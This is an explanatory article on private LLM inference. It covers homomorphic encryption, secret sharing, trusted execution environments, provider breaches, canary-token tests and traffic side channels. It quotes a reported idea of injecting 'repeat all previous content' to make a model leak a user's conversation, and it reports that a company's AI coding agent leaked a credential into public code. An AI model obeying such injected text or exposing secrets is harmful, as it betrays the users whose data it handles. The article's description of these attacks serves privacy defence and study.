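Matrix multiplication now takes most of the computing time. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* timed an older method on one layer of Llama 3 8B and found that matrix multiplication took 44.8 of the 59.2 seconds. The non-linear functions, which had given cryptographers much trouble, took 5.3 seconds. Much of the multiplication time was spent converting the model's weights into the huge polynomials that CKKS works with. Jayashankar and colleagues put the memory needed for Llama 3 8B in this form at 112 terabytes, about 7,000 times what the weights normally take at 16 bits each. They found a regularity in the converted weights that let them compress the data more than a hundredfold. Themis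 arranges the data so that the server can convert a weight once and use it several times.

### Splitting the prompt between two servers

*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) uses secret sharing instead of FHE. The client splits its prompt into two secret shares and sends one to each of two servers, which compute on the shares together. For comparisons, the servers use masked values and prepared keys, much as Ryffel and colleagues did. With one GPU in each server, a pass over a 64-token input to Llama 3.1 8B took 10.6 seconds, less time than any of the academic FHE runs took to process a prompt.

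This speed requires a lot of data. Each pass uses up a fresh set of keys, 160 gigabytes in this case, which a trusted dealer or another protocol has to prepare. The servers also exchange data throughout the pass. For GPT-Neo, a smaller model, each server sent 3.9 gigabytes to process 128 tokens. The computation is therefore much slower when the servers are far apart. With BERT-base, a language model from 2018, Ma and colleagues measured 1.1 seconds on their own machines but projected 9.9 seconds over a wide-area network.

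The user also has to trust that the two servers will never pool their shares, since together they could read everything. Secure two-party inference gives a stronger guarantee because the user's own device holds one of the shares, but the device then has to exchange data with the server throughout the computation. Ma and colleagues also tested BOLT, a system of this kind, on a BERT model without a GPU. A single 128-token input took about five minutes and 58 gigabytes of communication. Transferring that much over a home connection of 100 megabits per second would take 77 minutes.

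| System | Model | Hardware | Speed | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bel-0, Belfort | Llama 3.1 8B | Eight B200s | 1.7 tokens per second | 1.4 MB for a 100-token answer, after 45 GB of keys once |
| Cerium, Jayashankar and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Eight B200s | 43 seconds to the first token | Encrypted prompt and answer, plus keys once |
| *Cachemir* | Llama 3 8B | GPU | 97 seconds per token | Encrypted prompt and answer, plus keys once |
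| Themis, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* | Llama 3 8B | One H100 | 366 seconds for a pass over 128 tokens | Encrypted prompt and answer, plus keys once |
| FuseFSS, Ma and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Two servers with one GPU each | 10.6 seconds for a pass over 64 tokens | Gigabytes between the servers, plus 160 GB of keys for every pass |

### How far this is from the models people use

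Every system in the table runs a model with eight billion weights, while the largest open models passed a trillion in 2025. Belfort concedes that its model is far behind the best ones in reasoning and knowledge, and it plans successors with 27 and 70 billion weights.

Ordinary inference is also getting faster. NVIDIA advertises 1,000 tokens per second for a single user of gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, on B200 chips. *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* (Willison, 2026) describes a chip built only for that model, with its weights rounded to between three and six bits. Bel-0 runs a more exact version of the same model 10,000 times more slowly. Many current models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. At Bel-0's speed, 5,000 tokens of reasoning would take 49 minutes.

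Belfort estimates that several users sharing one B200 could get 2,800 tokens per dollar. That is about 3.6 cents for a 100-token answer, or $357 per million tokens, while NVIDIA quotes two cents per million for gpt-oss on the same chip. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but a gap this large would deter most companies.

Before Bel-0 appeared, Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026) judged in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* that existing systems were still far from practical deployment. That remains true for live conversation with a leading model, but Bel-0 makes some slower work plausible, such as classifying confidential documents or summarising records overnight. Belfort hopes that dedicated chips will make encrypted AI cheaper than running a model in-house by 2029.

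### Cheaper ways to hide a prompt

Because encryption slows models down so much, some researchers have tried disguising the numbers instead, for example by shuffling them. A function such as ReLU treats each number separately, so shuffling doesn't change the result for any of them. The parties can therefore shuffle a hidden state (the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model), let a server apply the function in plaintext, and put the results back in order. A list of 4,096 numbers has too many possible orders for anyone to try them all, and the designers of several schemes took this as evidence of security.

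Thomas, Zahran and colleagues showed in *Hidden No More* (2025) that an attacker can recover the prompt one token at a time without finding the order. The attacker runs the model on each token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the first token and compares the resulting hidden state with the observed one. When they match, the attacker keeps that token and moves on to the next. This works because, in models of this kind, the hidden state at any position depends only on the text up to that point. Llama 3.1 has 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary, so a 50-token prompt takes at most about 6.4 million tries, which is easily feasible.

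Shuffling barely slows this attack down. Suppose the true hidden state is (0.3, −1.2, 2.0) and the server sees (2.0, 0.3, −1.2). The attacker sorts both lists from smallest to largest and gets (−1.2, 0.3, 2.0) for each. Real hidden states have thousands of entries, so two different tokens are very unlikely to give the same sorted list. Thomas, Zahran and colleagues recovered prompts almost perfectly and broke three published schemes, some of which had supposed proofs of security.

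Adding random noise makes an exact match impossible, but the attacker can still pick the closest candidate. To prevent this, the noise has to be large enough that a wrong token looks closer than the right one, and that much noise is likely to spoil the model's answer too. The attacker needs the model's weights, which a provider always has. These schemes fail the simulation test that the cryptographic protocols pass, because nobody could produce a convincing shuffled hidden state without knowing the prompt.

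### One request to a protected machine

The companies that offer private inference at scale rely on TEEs, where the model works on the plaintext prompt. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, sets out how such a service handles a request. For the user with the blood test, it would go roughly like this:

1. The provider publishes the server's source code and a fingerprint of the finished program. The fingerprint is a short string that comes out differently if anyone changes even one byte.
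2. When the machine starts, the hardware measures the software it loads. It then signs an attestation that contains this fingerprint and a public encryption key, whose secret half stays inside the TEE.
3. The user's app fetches the attestation. It checks that a genuine chip signed it and that the fingerprint matches the published one. If either check fails, the app should refuse to send anything.
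4. The app encrypts the question with the machine's key. A reseller may pass the message along without being able to open it.
5. Inside the TEE, a small program called a proxy decrypts the question and hands it to the model on the GPU.
6. The proxy encrypts the answer with a key that the app supplied and sends it back. If the code does what the provider promised, the machine then discards the plaintext.

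Public logs keep the attestations, so an auditor can look up later which code ran on a given day.

Large models need GPUs, but until recently only ordinary processors had protected areas. Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU to offer one, and its protected area covers the whole chip, according to *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research lab. Nvidia attributes the remaining slowdown mainly to the encrypted link between processor and GPU and to the extra time needed to start each piece of work. A well-configured server with Nvidia's newer chips loses about 1 to 3 per cent of its throughput, while a badly configured one can lose 30 to 40 per cent. Even the larger loss is small compared with Bel-0's factor of 70, and the provider can run its largest models for many users at once.

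### Who offers it

In June 2024, Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests that need more computing power than an iPhone's own chip can provide. Apple builds the servers from its own chips and publishes their software for researchers to inspect. It also left out the tools that administrators normally use to look inside a running machine. An iPhone will not send a request to a server unless that server's software appears in a public log.

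Meta announced a similar system, Private Processing, in April 2025. It lets WhatsApp use AI to summarise messages and suggest wording without Meta being able to read the messages. Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which runs on Google's own AI chips and at first served a few Pixel phone features. Apple and Google both make the AI chips and run the service, so their users have fewer independent parties to rely on than users of a service that runs on another company's chips.

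These systems began as features in phones and messaging apps and are now reaching chatbots. Moxie Marlinspike, founder of the encrypted messaging app Signal, has built a chatbot called Confer. It encrypts conversations with a key that stays on the user's device, and people with the expertise can check the server's code, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal's founder is building a private chatbot*. In March 2026 Marlinspike announced that Meta AI would adopt Confer's technology, as LLMBase's *Signal Creator Moxie Marlinspike Brings Encryption Technology to Meta AI* (2026) reported. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had already published white papers on the idea.

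Adoption of TEEs is still low on the open market. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many AI providers, processes roughly 25 trillion tokens a day. Miller estimates that providers relying on TEEs handle 0.5 per cent or less of those tokens.

### How protected machines have failed

Several of these smaller providers had serious security failures in November 2026. The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone trying to use them. OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which sells only TEE-based inference. An attacker had got in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE, and the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. A TEE would have stopped this attack if Phala had used it properly.

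Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker ran malicious code at NEAR AI, another TEE provider, even though the hardware worked. NEAR serves its models with SGLang, an open-source program with an administrative function for loading new weights. That function can also run code, so it is meant to be protected by a password, but NEAR never set one. The attacker got a request past NEAR's proxy and reached the function. Attestation could not have prevented this, because it identifies the software without showing whether the software is safe. The company teemoon, which reviews NEAR's published software, had noted the missing password in August but missed the bug in the proxy and the function that could run code.

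In the autumn of 2025, academic teams also published three attacks on the hardware itself, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, someone with access to the server inserts a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. Battering RAM used a board that cost about $50 to redirect memory accesses and get at protected data on Intel and AMD servers with an older type of memory. WireTap used a similar board to steal the key with which an Intel processor signs its attestations. TEE.fail extended the method to current memory and to the Intel and AMD technologies that cloud companies now use for confidential computing, with equipment costing under $1,000. The TEE.fail team also used forged attestations to undermine Nvidia's GPU protection. With a forged attestation, a user's app would accept a machine that protected nothing.

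WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the way these processors encrypt memory. Writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext, so someone watching the memory can recognise repeated values and work back from them to secret keys. The homomorphic schemes prevent this by adding fresh randomness to every encryption. Chip makers leave this randomness out because storing and checking it for all of a server's memory would slow the machine down.

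Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind, so they did not treat the attacks as flaws to repair. AMD did issue patches for StackWarp, an attack that needs no extra hardware and lets whoever controls an AMD server tamper with a protected program running on it. Researchers at the German security centre CISPA published StackWarp in January 2026.

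The chip makers' answer is reasonable when a customer rents a machine from a large cloud company and worries about other tenants or a rogue administrator. It is less reassuring to the user of a hosted chatbot, because the party the user wants to keep out may have physical control of the servers. Apple tries to reduce this risk by photographing server components during manufacture and fitting a tamper switch. Its relays also hide who sent a request, which makes it hard to steer one person's questions to a compromised machine. Users still have to rely on Apple to do all this.

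### Mathematics or machinery

With FHE, the secrecy of the question depends on Ring-LWE staying hard to solve, on sound parameters and on the app that holds the key. Even if the provider opened its servers or changed its code, it would have only ciphertext. With a TEE, the user relies on a chip maker to design the processor well and guard its signing keys. The published code also has to be free of security flaws, the operator has to turn the protection on, and nobody with physical access can open the machine. Hazy Research described its own reliance on the heads of Nvidia and AMD as "in Jensen and Lisa We Trust". Its demonstration also ran on Microsoft's cloud with closed-source software, so its users had to trust Microsoft too.

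The plaintext in a TEE exists only briefly, whereas a future attack on the mathematics could decrypt stored FHE ciphertexts. Someone who breaks in the next day should find nothing readable, as long as the machine discarded the plaintext and has deleted the keys it used. A well-run TEE removes most of the risk for users who mainly worry about a breach of stored chats, and it can run a far better model than any FHE system can. It does much less for users who think the provider itself might try to read their conversations.

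Anyone who can replace the key that encrypts a TEE's replies with their own can read those replies without breaking into the TEE. Venice, a service that resells private inference, sent that key alongside the encrypted question rather than inside it, and Venice's own server rewrote the key on every request. In November 2026 the security researcher KTibow pointed out that a Venice insider, or anyone who broke into its servers, could substitute their own key and read the replies.

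## Who receives the answer, and can the provider keep it?

The Venice flaw depends on who holds the key that decrypts a reply, and so does a provider's ability to log a readable copy of an answer it computed under encryption. With FHE, the server can run the model without being able to read the output, though people often assume otherwise. In the toy calculation, the server computed the pair (434, 9986), which the client decrypts to 26. The server can store that pair for years, but without the client's key, 17, it can't determine that the result is 26.

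A provider could also keep a complete chatbot reply without being able to read it. The server that Kanpak and Unat built keeps a copy of every encrypted list that marks a chosen token, so that the client can collect the copies at the end. A provider that kept its own set would have a full, encrypted log of the conversation. It also couldn't read the reply in systems where the client picks each token, because the client encrypts its choice before sending it back. But with GPT-2 small, that client would have to stay online for 4.72 hours to get 16 tokens.

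In an interactive protocol, the last message determines who learns the answer. Each side ends up with a share of the result, such as 76 for the client and −50 for the server. In the standard design, the server sends its share to the client, which adds the two and gets 26. The server's log contains −50, a random number. If the client sent its 76 to the server instead, the server would learn the answer, and nothing else in the protocol would have to change.

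### How the provider can end up with the answer

Some services exist to inform the provider, as when a lender scores a loan application, an insurer prices a policy, a bank looks for fraud or a platform checks posts for abuse. Encryption can still help a loan applicant, because the lender could learn the score without seeing the payslips behind it.

FHE suits these services badly because the applicant holds the key. The applicant would have to decrypt the score and report it, and could report a better one. Secret sharing has a similar weakness, since an applicant who adds 10 to their own share adds 10 to the result, and a protocol that assumes semi-honest parties won't detect this. The lender therefore needs a protocol that also defends against cheating clients. Even then, the usual definition of security only guarantees that the lender learns nothing beyond the score and what can be inferred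 from it.

A designer might also let the server see the model's final scores, because finding the largest of 50,257 encrypted scores takes a lot of computation. The saving can be tiny. Kanpak and Unat found that moving this step from the server to the client cut the server's time per token by only 2.2 per cent. The same issue arises in two-server systems, such as the one Ma and colleagues tested, where each server finishes with a share of the scores. Both servers should send their shares to the client. If one server collected both shares to pick the next token, it could read the reply even though nobody had combined the shares of the prompt.

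A provider that sees the scores can also learn about the question. It has the weights, so it can run the model on a guessed prompt and compare the resulting scores with the ones it saw. If it knew everything in the user's message except the HbA1c value, it could try all 111 values from 4.0 to 15.0 per cent and keep the one whose scores came closest. If the design revealed the scores after every token of the prompt, the provider could rebuild the prompt one token at a time, much as Thomas, Zahran and colleagues did with shuffled hidden states.

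The user's own app can give the answer away too, without any fault in the cryptography. The proof covers the messages of the protocol and stops when the client has decrypted the reply. After that, the app might:

- upload the conversation so that it appears on the user's other devices;
- save "user has diabetes" to a memory feature that the provider stores;
- attach the reply to a thumbs-down rating;
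- include the text on the screen in a crash report.

The app can protect history and memory by encrypting them under a key that stays with the user, as Confer does with its conversations. For a follow-up question, the app has to encrypt the earlier exchange along with the new question. Feedback and crash reports are harder to protect, because a person at the company is meant to read them. The app can at least show the user what it is about to send.

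### How much a score reveals

When the provider does receive a result, the input may not stay hidden for long. Suppose an insurer computes three scores from an applicant's encrypted data. The applicant is 40 years old, has an HbA1c of 52 in the unit that many laboratories use in place of percentages (it equals about 6.9 per cent), and smokes 9 cigarettes a day. The hidden input is therefore (40, 52, 9). The insurer's weights and the scores it receives are:

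| Weights | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 40 + 52 | 92 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 52 + 9 | 61 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 40 + 9 | 49 |

The insurer knows the weights, so it has three equations with three unknowns and can recover all three values even though the encryption worked. The scores add up to 202, which counts each value twice, so the values add up to 101. Subtracting each score from 101 gives 9 cigarettes (101 − 92), an age of 40 (101 − 61) and an HbA1c of 52 (101 − 49).

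Returning fewer scores would give only limited protection. If the insurer received only 92 and 61, and all three values were whole numbers, 62 combinations would fit. But the insurer very probably knows the applicant's age from the application form, which leaves only one combination. Even a single score can reveal all three values if the provider picks the weights for that purpose. With weights of (10000, 100, 1), the score is 405,209, and its digits show the values 40, 52 and 9.

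A real model is more complex than a weighted sum, so the equations are harder to solve, but outputs still leak inputs. In *Inference Privacy*, Tian and Tandon (2024) start from this threat, citing research in which an attacker reconstructed a user's input from a model's output.

A yes/no answer limits how much each query can reveal. If each of the three values can be any whole number from 0 to 99, there are a million possible inputs, and one yes or no reveals at most one bit, which at best halves that number. But repeated queries can reveal the whole input. Asking "is the HbA1c at least 50?" and then moving the threshold up or down finds the exact value in seven questions, and 20 well-chosen questions can determine all three values. A client that answers yes/no questions therefore also has to limit how many it answers. Even a single answer may reveal what the user wants to hide, such as whether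 the applicant has diabetes.

Written replies can carry far more data. Each token of Llama 3.1 is one of 128,256 possibilities, or about 17 bits, so a 100-token reply could in principle carry 1,700 bits, enough for every number in a lab report. The provider may not even need to hide the data in the text. Miller reproduces a post in which KTibow, who found the Venice flaw, said that Venice or Phala could insert the instruction "repeat all previous content" and read the user's conversation in the reply. This works only for someone who can read the replies, so it matters a great deal who holds the key to them.

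### Adding noise to the answer

A client that has to give the provider a score can blur it first by adding random noise. Tian and Tandon call this output perturbation. They build on differential privacy, a standard originally meant for databases, which requires that a published result hardly change when one person's record does. Their version compares two possible inputs from the same user. For any inputs a and b that are no further apart than a chosen distance α, and any set S of possible results, it requires

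Pr[noisy answer to a is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[noisy answer to b is in S]

The number ε sets the strength of the protection. When it is close to zero, the two inputs produce nearly the same range of answers, so the provider can learn little from the answer about which input was real. A larger ε makes the inputs easier to tell apart. The user can choose a larger α for data they consider more private.

The necessary noise depends on how much the model's output can change when its input changes. The insurer's first score rises by one point for each point of HbA1c. To hide differences of up to 10 points at ε = 1, the client can draw Laplace noise with an average size of 10. Suppose the insurer already knows the applicant's age and thinks HbA1c values of 42 (healthy, or nearly so) and 52 (diabetic) are equally likely. The table below shows what it can learn from the noisy score.

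| ε | Average error in the score | The most certain the insurer can become |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 points | 52 per cent |
| 0.5 | 20 points | 62 per cent |
| 1 | 10 points | 73 per cent |
| 5 | 2 points | 99 per cent |

A score of 92 is useless to the insurer if the average error is 100 points. If the average error is 2 points, the score is useful, but the insurer can be almost certain that the applicant has diabetes. In Tian and Tandon's experiments, too, stronger privacy often made the model less useful.

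Repeated answers make the conflict worse because the ε values of separate answers about the same input add up, as Tian and Tandon prove. To release all three scores at a total ε of 1, the client can give each an ε of one third, which triples the average error to 30 points. A provider that got 100 noisy copies of one score could average them and typically come within about 1.4 points of the true score, so the client has to refuse repeated queries or reuse the same noise for them.

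Differential privacy needs far less noise for statistics about many people than for a result about one person. If scores can range over 200 points and an insurer wants only the average for 10,000 applicants, noise of about 0.02 points hides any single applicant's contribution at ε = 1. Hiding one applicant's own score at the same ε takes noise of about 200 points. A decision about one person has to depend on that person's data, so noise strong enough to hide the data also ruins the decision.

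Nobody can accurately calculate the maximum rate at which a large model's output can change with its input, so designers use an upper bound, and a loose bound makes them add more noise than necessary. The user can add noise to the input instead, which works with any model, but the model then responds to a slightly altered version of it.

Text is harder still because it isn't obvious which inputs count as close. Tian and Tandon give the example of "uninformed", which is one letter away from "uniformed" but much closer in meaning to "uneducated". A client that protected only against small changes in spelling would not hide whether a user wrote "diabetic" or "healthy".

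### Why a decrypted number can expose the key

As noted earlier, a client that returns decrypted CKKS results can expose its secret key, because each result still contains the encryption error.

In the toy calculation, the client decrypts (434, 9986) to 2608, which stands for 26.08. If the client reports 26.08 to the server, the server can subtract 2608 from 9986 to get 7378, then divide by 434 to get exactly 17, the client's secret key. A real key consists of thousands of numbers, but a ring-based ciphertext also provides thousands of equations. One exact result can be enough to recover the key, because it removes the unknown errors from those equations and leaves ordinary algebra.

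Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio published this attack in 2021 and showed that it worked against the main open-source CKKS libraries of the time. CKKS had met the usual definition of security, which covers only attackers who never see a decryption. Schemes that work with exact whole numbers are safer against this attack because decryption rounds the error away before anyone sees the result.

In 2022 Li, Micciancio and two colleagues used a form of differential privacy to calculate how much extra noise a client needs to add to hide the error. The noise makes the result less precise, so designers were tempted to add only enough to hide the typical error. Qian Guo and colleagues showed in 2024 that noise chosen this way can still let an attacker recover the key, so the client has to add enough to hide the largest error the computation could produce.

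If an encrypted chatbot's app leaked the words of a reply, it would reveal the conversation without endangering the key, because choosing a token discards the small digits of the scores, which contain the error. But a crash report that included the raw decrypted scores could let the provider recover the key and read everything else the user had encrypted with it.

If an applicant decrypts a CKKS score and passes it on to a lender or insurer, the service has to protect both the applicant's key and the applicant's inputs. Noise that hides differences of several points in HbA1c will normally be far larger than the encryption error, so it should protect the key too. But noise that protects the key can be a tiny fraction of a point, and the insurer could still solve its three equations.

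### Zero data retention as a promise

Providers can still read the answers that most hosted models return, so users' privacy depends on what providers choose to keep. Users can't check whether a provider honours a promise of zero data retention, and the promise doesn't stop anyone from reading the data while the server is using it.

The promise also covers only the company that made it. A request that goes through an aggregator such as OpenRouter may pass through several other companies, and each of them can see the whole prompt and answer, according to anoni.net's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). OpenRouter lets programmers restrict a request to endpoints (providers' access points for particular models) with zero data retention. Turning off training in the account settings excludes providers that train on the data, but not those that only store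 it.

Miller describes TEEs as a way for providers to give evidence that they keep their promise to discard the plaintext, since attestation can show that the server runs code that does so. With FHE, that promise hardly matters for the conversation itself, because the provider has only ciphertext to keep.

### The 20 million chats in the *New York Times* case

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to see what ChatGPT had told its users. In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The order overrode OpenAI's 30-day limit on keeping deleted chats, but the duty to preserve new chats ended in late September 2025. OpenAI said the order didn't affect business customers with zero data retention, because it had none of their chats stored.

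The court then ordered OpenAI to hand over chats, 20 million of them according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on protected hardware. OpenAI had to remove identifying details first. It objected that nearly all of the chats had nothing to do with the dispute, but the magistrate judge held to her order, and a district judge upheld it in January 2026. The rulings decided who may see the chats but not the copyright claim.

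Standard encrypted inference would have prevented this disclosure. OpenAI could have handed over 20 million sets of ciphertext, but the keys would have been on the users' devices. A court could still have ordered an individual user to produce their own chats. The newspaper would also have lost evidence it considered relevant, and others with legitimate claims against a provider could lose evidence in the same way.

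However, the protection would have depended on the whole product. ChatGPT shows users their past chats on every device, and if OpenAI had stored that history in readable form, the court could have ordered the company to hand it over even if inference was encrypted. OpenAI responded to the case by announcing a long-term plan for client-side encryption of ChatGPT messages, which the essay interprets as a plan for TEEs. The essay also quotes OpenAI's intention to pass the most serious cases of misuse to a small team of human reviewers, so some readable content would still reach the company.

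### Two million prompts with planted secrets

Until November 2026 there was little public evidence about whether smaller providers kept their promises. HD Moore, chief research officer of the industrial security company Dragos, then published the tests mentioned earlier. Moore (2026) reports in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that his team put traps in two million prompts and found three breached providers, theft of prompts and ignored retention settings.

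The traps are called canary tokens. Each prompt contained a web link and working login details, such as a key to an empty account at the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS). The team sent the prompts between July and November. Each secret went into only one prompt, so any use of it showed which prompt someone had read, which provider had received it, and whether the prompt was marked for zero data retention.

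The largest breach involved a couple of hundred AWS keys that the team sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the attacker took every request from those periods. The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before they reached a model, so the attacker must have been copying traffic as it arrived. The attacker began testing some of the keys within hours. The same attacker appears to have been inside two of the providers at once. In two of the three breaches, some of the stolen requests carried the zero-retention flag.

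None of the three providers knew about the theft until Dragos told them, and the earliest breach dated to mid-July. Constantin (2026) reported in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that the providers had handled real requests alongside the traps, so the attackers almost certainly took customers' prompts as well. Moore commented that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside."

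Other prompts leaked without a break-in. On a marketplace where people resell access to AI models, sellers offered the lowest prices, turned on logging and collected the prompts. One seller, on a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand. One planted key reached the marketplace through another company's router, which forwarded some of its traffic there without telling customers.

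A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos did not name, opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. In one case, someone posted a planted link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt. People opened it within two minutes on six devices in Beijing and Shanghai. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy of the prompt.

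OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) set out the company's response on 22 November. OpenRouter removed the three providers, withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution, and notified customers who might be affected. The tests had shown no breach of OpenRouter itself. The company is now adapting Dragos's method for regular checks, and an endpoint must pass validation to regain the label. As of 1 December, OpenRouter had not named the three providers.

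Two days after OpenRouter's announcement, the Chinese company MiniMax said that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, including ones marked for zero retention, and had automatically opened some of the links. It switched the mechanism off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the recorded links. Apart from the opened links, it reported no sign that prompts or answers had reached outsiders.

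Encrypted inference would have prevented all of these leaks of prompt content if the user's own device had done the encrypting. A thief copying incoming traffic or a reseller logging everything would have got ciphertext, and a provider's scanner couldn't have opened links because it couldn't have read them. If the aggregator did the encrypting, it would still see the plaintext, and anyone who broke into its systems could read the prompts.

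The tests probably understate the problem. A canary token reveals a leak only if someone uses the planted secret, so a thief or employee who just reads prompts goes undetected. Canary tokens would also be a good way to test an encrypted service. The provider should never be able to read a planted key there, so if someone used one, the plaintext must have leaked, perhaps through the app.

### Other breaches in 2026

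Together AI told customers in *Security event* (2026) about a leak of prompts from June and July. The company had collected samples of customers' requests for software testing and stored them in a private online repository. According to Faisal's *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (2026), an AI coding agent then put a credential for that repository into the company's public code, and an intruder used it to download the samples. They included five credentials that the researchers had planted. Under FHE, the intruder would have downloaded ciphertext, but Together AI would have needed another way to test its software.

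Another provider, Fireworks AI, disclosed its second security incident of this kind in November. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the incident exposed customer data, including some conversations with Notion AI, the assistant in a popular note-taking app. Notion's users may never have heard of Fireworks. Encrypting those chats from the user's device to the model would have protected them, but it would also have prevented Notion's own servers from reading them.

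NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes the attack on its servers in the same month. On 8 November the attacker could have watched requests on the affected server, including those in confidential mode, which used a TEE. FHE would have kept these requests hidden. The attacker downloaded the names and email addresses of about 100 users and some details of their plans and balances, which FHE would not have protected. They also took the chat history of 18 AI agents that ran outside the TEE. Encrypted inference would have protected that history only if NEAR AI had also stored it encrypted under the users' keys.

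### Customers who want more than a promise

In September 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) relayed reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton had restricted their use of Anthropic's models after Anthropic changed its data retention policy. Nvidia reportedly moved sensitive work to its own models, and Booz Allen barred Anthropic's models from proprietary cybersecurity work. Encrypted inference would have removed the reason for these restrictions, as far as they concerned the content of prompts and answers.

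The AI company Cohere offered its customers trusted execution environments (TEEs) at no extra charge. It promises that neither it nor the cloud company can see their data, and it plans to publish the software so that auditors can check this. Kerner found it unclear whether customers could verify the machine on every request or only when it starts.

A dispute at OpenAI was about what its models might have learned from a customer. The company could not rule out that a mathematician's private research, which he had worked on with its coding tool Codex, had helped its model solve part of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If OpenAI had held only ciphertext, it could have ruled this out, because a model can't learn mathematics from data that looks like noise. But the mathematician couldn't have done the same work on Bel-0, because its prompts are short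 and its model is much weaker.

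## What does the provider still see or control around the encrypted computation?

A provider that holds only ciphertext still knows when each request arrived, which network address it came from and how large it was. Belfort says this is true of Bel-0 and of any cloud service: "Encryption hides what a request says, not that it was made." The provider may also write the app that encrypts the requests, and it may own the search engine or calendar that an assistant uses for the user. The security proof doesn't cover any of these, because it applies only to the protocol's messages.

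### Time, address and size

The provider can still see when encrypted questions arrive and which network they come from. It learns very little from a single question sent at two in the morning, but more from forty questions over three weeks, especially if the first came from a hospital's wifi network. The user's choice of product can also reveal the topic. For example, a provider that offers a model for medical questions learns the topic when a user selects it, because the server has to know which weights to run.

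In an ordinary service these traces matter mainly to outsiders, since the provider can read the prompt. Under encrypted inference the provider, like an outsider, cannot read the prompt, but it can observe the traces better because it sees the requests of all its users and can time them at its own server without interference from the network.

### Guessing a topic from encrypted traffic

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, measured how much an attacker can learn by watching a user's connection without being able to decrypt it. The attacker might be an internet service provider, a government or someone on the same café wifi.

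The attack works because chatbots stream their answers, often one token at a time, and because TLS, the encryption that protects web connections, adds a constant number of bytes to whatever it encrypts. Suppose TLS adds 100 bytes and the answer begins "A value of". The packets are then 101, 106 and 103 bytes long, counting the spaces. The attacker subtracts 100 from each and gets token lengths of 1, 6 and 3 characters. Weiss and colleagues had earlier trained a language model to guess whole sentences from such lengths. McDonald and Bar Or tried to identify only the topic, which is also possible when a provider sends several tokens together.

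The researchers chose the legality of money laundering as the topic to detect. They used a language model to help write 100 versions of the question and sent each version to 28 commercial models 100 times. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They recorded the size of every packet and the time between packets, then trained classifiers on this data to distinguish the money laundering questions from the unrelated ones. They kept 20 of the 100 versions out of training to test whether the classifiers could recognise the topic in new wording.

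The score combines the share of flagged conversations that are really about the topic with the share of conversations about the topic that get flagged. A perfect classifier scores 100 per cent and guessing scores about 50. The best classifier for each model scored from 71 per cent for one of Amazon's models to 100 per cent for Mistral Large, and above 90 per cent for 21 of the 28 models.

McDonald and Bar Or also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic, which is closer to real surveillance. For 17 models, they projected that an attacker could catch one in five of these conversations with no false alarms. That projection is fragile because, judging by the published figures, the test set appears to have had only about 2,300 unrelated questions. One false alarm among those would mean more than four among 10,000, and precision, the share of flagged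 conversations that are actually on the topic, would fall from 100 per cent to under 5. The researchers advise a conservative reading. However, their attack improved as they collected more data, and a real attacker could watch the same person over many conversations.

### Which of these attacks work against FHE

Packet sizes revealed most of the information. The classifiers typically scored about 97 per cent using sizes alone and about 72 per cent using timing alone. FHE almost completely prevents the leak through sizes, because the ciphertexts of "a" and "diabetes" are equally large. Each streamed token of a Bel-0 answer adds about 9 kilobytes of traffic.

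FHE also closes much of the timing channel. Carlini and Nasr showed that attackers can exploit speculative decoding, in which the server guesses several tokens ahead and checks them together, so predictable text arrives faster than surprising text. An FHE server can't check whether a guess was right, so it can't skip the work. Zheng and colleagues exploited caches, which let a server answer faster when a prompt resembles one it recently processed. An attacker who shares the server can send guessed prompts and see which ones come back quickly. An FHE server can't detect a matching prompt, so it can't answer one faster.

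Encrypting the computation does not by itself hide the length of the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that the number of tokens in a reply can reveal the language of a translation or the category a model assigned to a text. An FHE server can count the tokens it generates, so the length stays hidden only if the system fixes the number beforehand, as Kanpak and Unat's does.

Suppose a health app, written by the provider, sends every lab report with the same instruction to say whether the result suggests diabetes and, if so, explain what to do next. A healthy user's answer takes 10 tokens and a diabetic user's takes 200. If the client stops the server when the answer ends, the provider learns the diagnosis from the answer's length without decrypting anything.

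| Trace | Chatbot that streams over an ordinary encrypted connection | Chatbot under FHE |
|---|---|---|
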